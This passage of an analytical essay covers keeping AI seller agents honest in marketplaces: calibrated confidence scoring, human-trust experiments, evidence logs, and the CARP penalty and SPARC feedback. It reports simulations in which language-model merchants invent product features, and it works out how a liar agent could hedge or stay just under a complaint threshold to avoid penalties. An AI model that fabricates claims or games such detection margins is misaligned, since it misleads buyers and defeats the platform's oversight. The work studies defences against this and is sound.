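| 70% | 270 | 50 | 84% |
| 90% | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| 95% | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 99% | 9 | 50 | 15% |

A buyer that reasons this way barely changes its opinion of an agent that said 60% and was wrong. An honest, well-calibrated agent should be wrong about 40% of the time when it says 60%, so the buyer doesn't have to be lenient to excuse the error.

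Liars will notice this and may start stating 60% confidence too. Hedging protects an agent from the consequences of a single error, but not from those of a bad record. Suppose nine in ten of liars' claims at 60% are false. After one error, there is still an 80% chance that the agent is honest. But if an agent makes ten claims at 60% and nine are false, that chance drops below 4%, because a liar would produce such a record about 39% of the time and an honest agent about 0.16% of the time.

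A liar that states 60% confidence and is wrong only half the time is much harder to catch. After five errors in ten claims, the chance that the agent is honest is still 88%, and the platform would need a far larger sample to be sure. However, this agent overstates its confidence by only ten points on average, so each claim misleads the buyer less.

These figures change if liars favor one confidence level. If they state 60% four times as often as honest agents do, and nine in ten of those claims are false, a single error at 60% leaves only an even chance that the speaker is honest. Stating 60% then gives honest agents less protection when they are wrong. A platform can at least measure the problem from past cases in which it established who was lying, and share the results with buyers so they don't have to guess.

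### How people judge confident mistakes

Human principals don't calculate these probabilities, but experiments suggest they react in roughly the same direction. *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) treats confidence as a kind of promise, in which the speaker accepts a penalty if the message proves unreliable. In three of its four experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one. They were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but once they learned the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident adviser more.

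In two of the experiments, some participants also followed an adviser who sounded sure, while others followed one who seemed more competent. When the advice turned out badly, the confident adviser lost more trust than the competent one. This supports the idea that listeners penalize advisers for the confidence they expressed as well as for the error. A seller's agent that buyers believed because of its record should therefore lose less trust over a mistake than one they believed because it claimed to be 99% sure.

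A confident error can also make a speaker's other claims less credible. In one experiment in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), as The Psychologist recounts, people first found the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the less confident one more credible. If buyers behave similarly, a confident mistake about delivery could make them trust the seller's agent less about capacity.

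Evidence can restore much of the credibility a source loses by being wrong. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, concluded that a source's credibility depends on whether its beliefs were justified. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, repeated the earlier paper's test online and added a case in which the speaker was right by luck. Their 217 participants read statements from two witnesses to a car accident. Both identified the same man as a passenger, one confidently and the other hesitantly. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose whose account to believe. They did this again after learning whether the identification was correct, and a third time after learning how good the witnesses' evidence had been.

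For 108 participants, both witnesses had picked the real passenger's identical twin by mistake. For the other 109, both had picked the right man, but camera footage showed that they couldn't have seen his face.

| What participants had learned | Confident witness's rating | Hesitant witness's rating | Share believing the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong man: nothing yet | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
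| The identification was wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had a twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| Right man: nothing yet | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| The identification was right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| The face wasn't visible | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The twin restored about four-fifths of the credibility the confident witness had lost. His rating stayed slightly below its starting point, although the 2008 study had found no lasting loss. In the other experiment, the confident witness lost credibility despite being right, because he had no good reason to be so sure.

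The hesitant witness's ratings point to a weakness in ordinary reputation. He was right and could have said so more firmly, yet the participants didn't rate him lower for hesitating. If buyers treat agents the same way, they will punish exaggeration but not strategic hedging, and only the scoring rule would discourage hedging.

These findings come from an imagined courtroom, where people expect to weigh evidence. A neutral source told the participants about the twin, whereas a seller whose packs have failed supplies its own excuse. Hedging in words may also protect a speaker less than the insurance argument implies. *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* (Mahr and Csibra, 2021) cites an experiment by Collins and Hahn in which speakers who introduced a falsehood with "I suspect that" still lost reputation.

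In Mahr and Csibra's three experiments, the more participants believed a statement, the more they held the speaker responsible if it was false. "I saw that" raised both belief and responsibility, while "somebody told me" lowered both. Participants commonly took an unqualified statement about a specific event as a claim to have witnessed it. A seller's agent that repeats a refurbisher's figure without naming the refurbisher may therefore be blamed as if it had claimed firsthand evidence.

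A marketplace also cannot rely on buyers alone to penalize overconfident agents. Participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* discounted overconfident advisers, but much less than they should have. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* adds that trusting confident people may be reasonable when everyone shares a goal, but exposes listeners to anyone who fakes confidence for gain. A seller's agent has a motive to fake confidence in every deal.

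### Logging the evidence behind a claim

Forgiving an error because the agent had good evidence requires knowing what evidence it had when it spoke. The platform should therefore log that evidence when the agent makes the claim, before anyone knows the result. Suppose the seller's agent states 95% confidence and the packs fail. If the log contains a recent lab report showing average capacity of 94%, the agent is in much the same position as the witness fooled by a twin. If the log contains only a product description, the agent had no basis for stating 95%.

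The platform should record which files the agent could open and which it opened. If the agent chose the evidence for the log itself, it could cite a good report and omit a bad one. A record of unopened files would also expose a careless agent that avoids checking its claims. Sellers won't want buyers to read these files, so the platform could keep them sealed and let a reviewer open them only after a dispute or in a random audit.

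Audits should include some claims that proved true, because an agent can be right by luck. Under the score, an agent that states 95% without any capacity data earns 0.2475 points if the packs happen to pass. As Pozzi and Mazzarella's participants recognized, such luck is no reason to trust the agent next time.

Good evidence shouldn't reduce the score's penalty for a false claim. If the platform halved the quadratic penalty for well-documented false claims, an agent with good documents and 70% confidence in a claim would get its best expected score by stating about 82%. The platform would do better to use the log for decisions outside the score, such as whether to exclude the agent or ask its principal for a larger deposit.

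### When the verdict itself is wrong

A faulty test can also produce a verdict of false. Suppose the lab fails 5% of good batches and passes 5% of bad ones. An honest agent that states 99% confidence in a batch, without allowing for lab errors, will then receive a verdict of false about 6% of the time instead of 1%. With one liar in ten agents, as before, an agent that receives this verdict at 99% confidence has a 52% chance of being honest. A buyer that ignored the lab's errors would put that chance at 15%. At 60% confidence, the same lab errors hardly change the inference. Unreliable tests therefore hurt confident honest agents most, so platforms should repeat the test before acting on a failure at 99%.

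Many markets have no lab and learn about false claims only from complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* proposes a penalty for this situation, called CARP. In its simulated marketplace, language models write product listings and sometimes invent features. Some of the buyers they mislead complain, and so do some satisfied buyers. A seller's penalty in each round is

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

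D is the share of buyers who complain, and τ is the complaint rate the platform forgives. The seller's reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1. The platform chooses c, the overall severity, and λ, which sets how much faster a trusted seller loses reputation.

The platform doesn't penalize a seller for complaints below the threshold τ. To set τ, it looks at the sellers with the fewest complaints, assumes that those complaints are mostly mistakes, and adds a margin. In the simulation, 5% of satisfied buyers complained and τ was about 7.5%. The reputation weight λ was about 3.6, so the penalty for each excess complaint was 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with no reputation. The researchers set higher penalties for trusted sellers because buyers scrutinize them less, which leaves more of their lies unreported. The platform can't observe how much less buyers scrutinize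 them, so it has to assume a figure.

CARP was the only penalty tested under which honest sellers kept 100% of their sales. Under the other penalties, they kept between 89% and 96%:

| Penalty | Sales kept by honest sellers |
|---|---|
| CARP | 100% |
| Beta reputation, based on all past results | 96% |
| Average that favours recent complaints | 96% |
| Alarm after enough excess complaints accumulate | 96% |
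| Flat penalty for every complaint | 91% |
| CARP without the forgiven margin | 89% |

The margin also gives liars some room. A careful liar can invent features until its complaint rate reaches τ and pay nothing. If misled buyers complain with probability d and satisfied ones with probability s, and the platform forgives a rate of (1 + m)s, the share of added claims that the liar can invent is

ms/(d − s).

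With s at 5% and m at one half, the liar can invent about 3% of its claims if 80% of misled buyers complain, 10% if only 30% do, and every claim if only 7.5% do. In the simulation, the best possible liar misled 2.3% of buyers under normal conditions, 8.8% when only 30% of misled buyers complained, and 12.5% when the rate of mistaken complaints quadrupled to 20%.

CARP ignores stated confidence, and a marketplace that asks for it would have to change the margin. Suppose again that 80% of misled buyers and 5% of satisfied ones complain. An honest seller that states 95% confidence should expect complaints from about 9% of its buyers, and one that states 70% should expect them from about 27%. Both rates are above 7.5%, so CARP would punish both sellers, and the one that admitted more doubt would suffer more. The platform should compare each seller's complaint rate with the rate its stated confidence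 predicts. It would have to estimate the predicted rate from experience, because buyers who were told "70%" may complain less when the packs fail.

### Telling an agent about the penalty and letting it feel one

The same simulation tested what stops models from inventing product features. It used four models, product catalogues from 3,350 real brands, and 30 competing merchants per market. In every round, one group of merchants read a rule that claims they couldn't back would lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer sales. With this penalty in force, about half of the claims they added were still invented.

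Another group received a method called SPARC. Their prompts did not include the rule, but whenever a merchant's reputation fell, the program added a short note that attributed the drop in reputation and sales to the latest change to the listing and instructed the merchant to reverse it. Under SPARC, the share of added claims that were invented fell to between 6% and 31%, depending on the model. A neutral note of similar length, sent at the same moments, had almost no effect.

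This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that describing a penalty in a prompt barely changes a model's stated confidence. Instead of relying on a general warning, a marketplace should report each loss to the agent and name the claim that caused it. The result doesn't show that the merchants had learned to value honesty. They may simply have followed the instruction in SPARC's note to undo their last change, which was often an invented feature. The researchers report that sending a version of the note in every round made merchants honest even when lying didn't lower their reputation, and attribute this to compliance.

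In a separate test, a warning about the reputation penalty cut invention to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but Gemma-3-27B stayed at 81% and Llama-3.3-70B at 72%. All four models are well behind current ones, which may respond differently to both warnings and losses.

### Ways to restore a reputation

The simplest forgiveness rule lets reputation recover with time. In CARP's simulation, a seller regains a fixed fraction of its lost reputation each round. If that fraction is 10%, a seller whose reputation has fallen from 1 to 0.6 recovers to above 0.8 after seven rounds without complaints, even if it sells nothing in those rounds. Recovery can also lead sellers to make false claims again. Merchants that received SPARC's note only after a loss resumed inventing features once their reputation had recovered. A version of the note that kept reminding them of the earlier loss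 kept the rate of invention steady at 16% for Gemma and 20% for Llama.

A better rule makes agents earn their recovery through new settled claims, as the honest residents did in Kramer and Rosenthal's simulation. The score does this without any special provision, but it isn't equally generous to everyone. With a prior of 50%, these are the average numbers of further honest claims that an agent needs to make up for one false claim:

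| Stated confidence | Loss from one false claim | Average gain per honest claim | Further claims needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 11 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.39 | 0.09 | about 4 |
| 95% | 0.65 | 0.20 | about 3 |

An agent that honestly states 60% confidence loses little when it is wrong, but it also has little information to sell and takes the longest to recover from the loss. A marketplace that wants to keep such sellers should judge them by whether they are wrong about as often as their stated confidence implies, because their total score mostly reflects how much they know.

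Prompt correction deserves credit because it can prevent harm. Suppose the buyer has ten days to decide, and the seller's agent starts by stating 95% confidence that the packs won't fail. After two days it finds a worse test report and lowers its figure to 60%. The platform could score each day's figure separately and take the average. If the packs fail, the agent loses about 0.22 points instead of the 0.65 it would have lost by staying at 95%. Since each day's weight is fixed, the agent does best to state its real belief every day, including the day it finds the worse report.

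The agent must stop earning credit for corrections once the buyer commits, unless the buyer can still cancel without a fee. Without this limit, the agent could claim 95% confidence until the buyer signs, then report its real belief of 20% to collect a good score. A correction made after the lab reports its result should earn no credit, because it gives the buyer no new information.

Severe cases need a reviewer. If a marketplace automatically excluded every agent that made a false claim at 95% confidence, then with the mix of agents used above, 1,000 claims at that confidence would lead to 95 exclusions, 45 of them of honest agents. A reviewer with access to the evidence log could separate many of the honest agents from the liars. Because reviews cost money, the platform should reserve them for false claims that combine high confidence with a valuable batch, and rely on the score for the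 rest. The reviewer should decide only on exclusion and deposits, since erasing the lost points would again encourage agents to exaggerate.

### Whether predictable forgiveness invites bluffing

An agent that knows which errors the platform forgives can plan to make them. If the first false claim in a year carries no penalty, a seller will save it for the largest deal. Arghal and colleagues use the same logic to prove that honest reporting breaks down when the user blames every failure on bad luck.

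CARP's designers tested whether a merchant could exploit the platform's tolerance for a small rate of complaints. They told a model that this tolerance existed and that it should stay just below the limit, which it had to find by watching its reputation. The model did this badly. Between 47% and 77% of the claims it added were invented, and its reputation collapsed as a result. The designers conclude that a real merchant could not exploit the tolerance.

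That conclusion is too optimistic. Before and during the collapse, these merchants misled between 24% and 35% of buyers, at least ten times as many as the ideal liar would have. A more capable model might mislead few enough buyers to keep its reputation, though it would then do less harm per round. The stronger defence is that the margin caps what a patient liar can gain, as long as misled buyers complain often enough.

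Confidence-weighted scoring handles bluffing better because it penalizes every error. Suppose an agent knows that seven of its claims are true and three are false, and it keeps its record calibrated by stating 70% confidence in all ten. It scores 0.40 in total, but would have scored 2.5 by stating its real beliefs. Losing those 2.1 points deters the agent if it values them more than the sales it gains from the three lies.

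For higher-value sales, a platform can still publish its forgiveness rules while keeping secret which batches it will test and which logs it will audit. An honest agent can then predict how the platform will treat its mistakes, but a dishonest one can't pick a claim that is sure to go untested.
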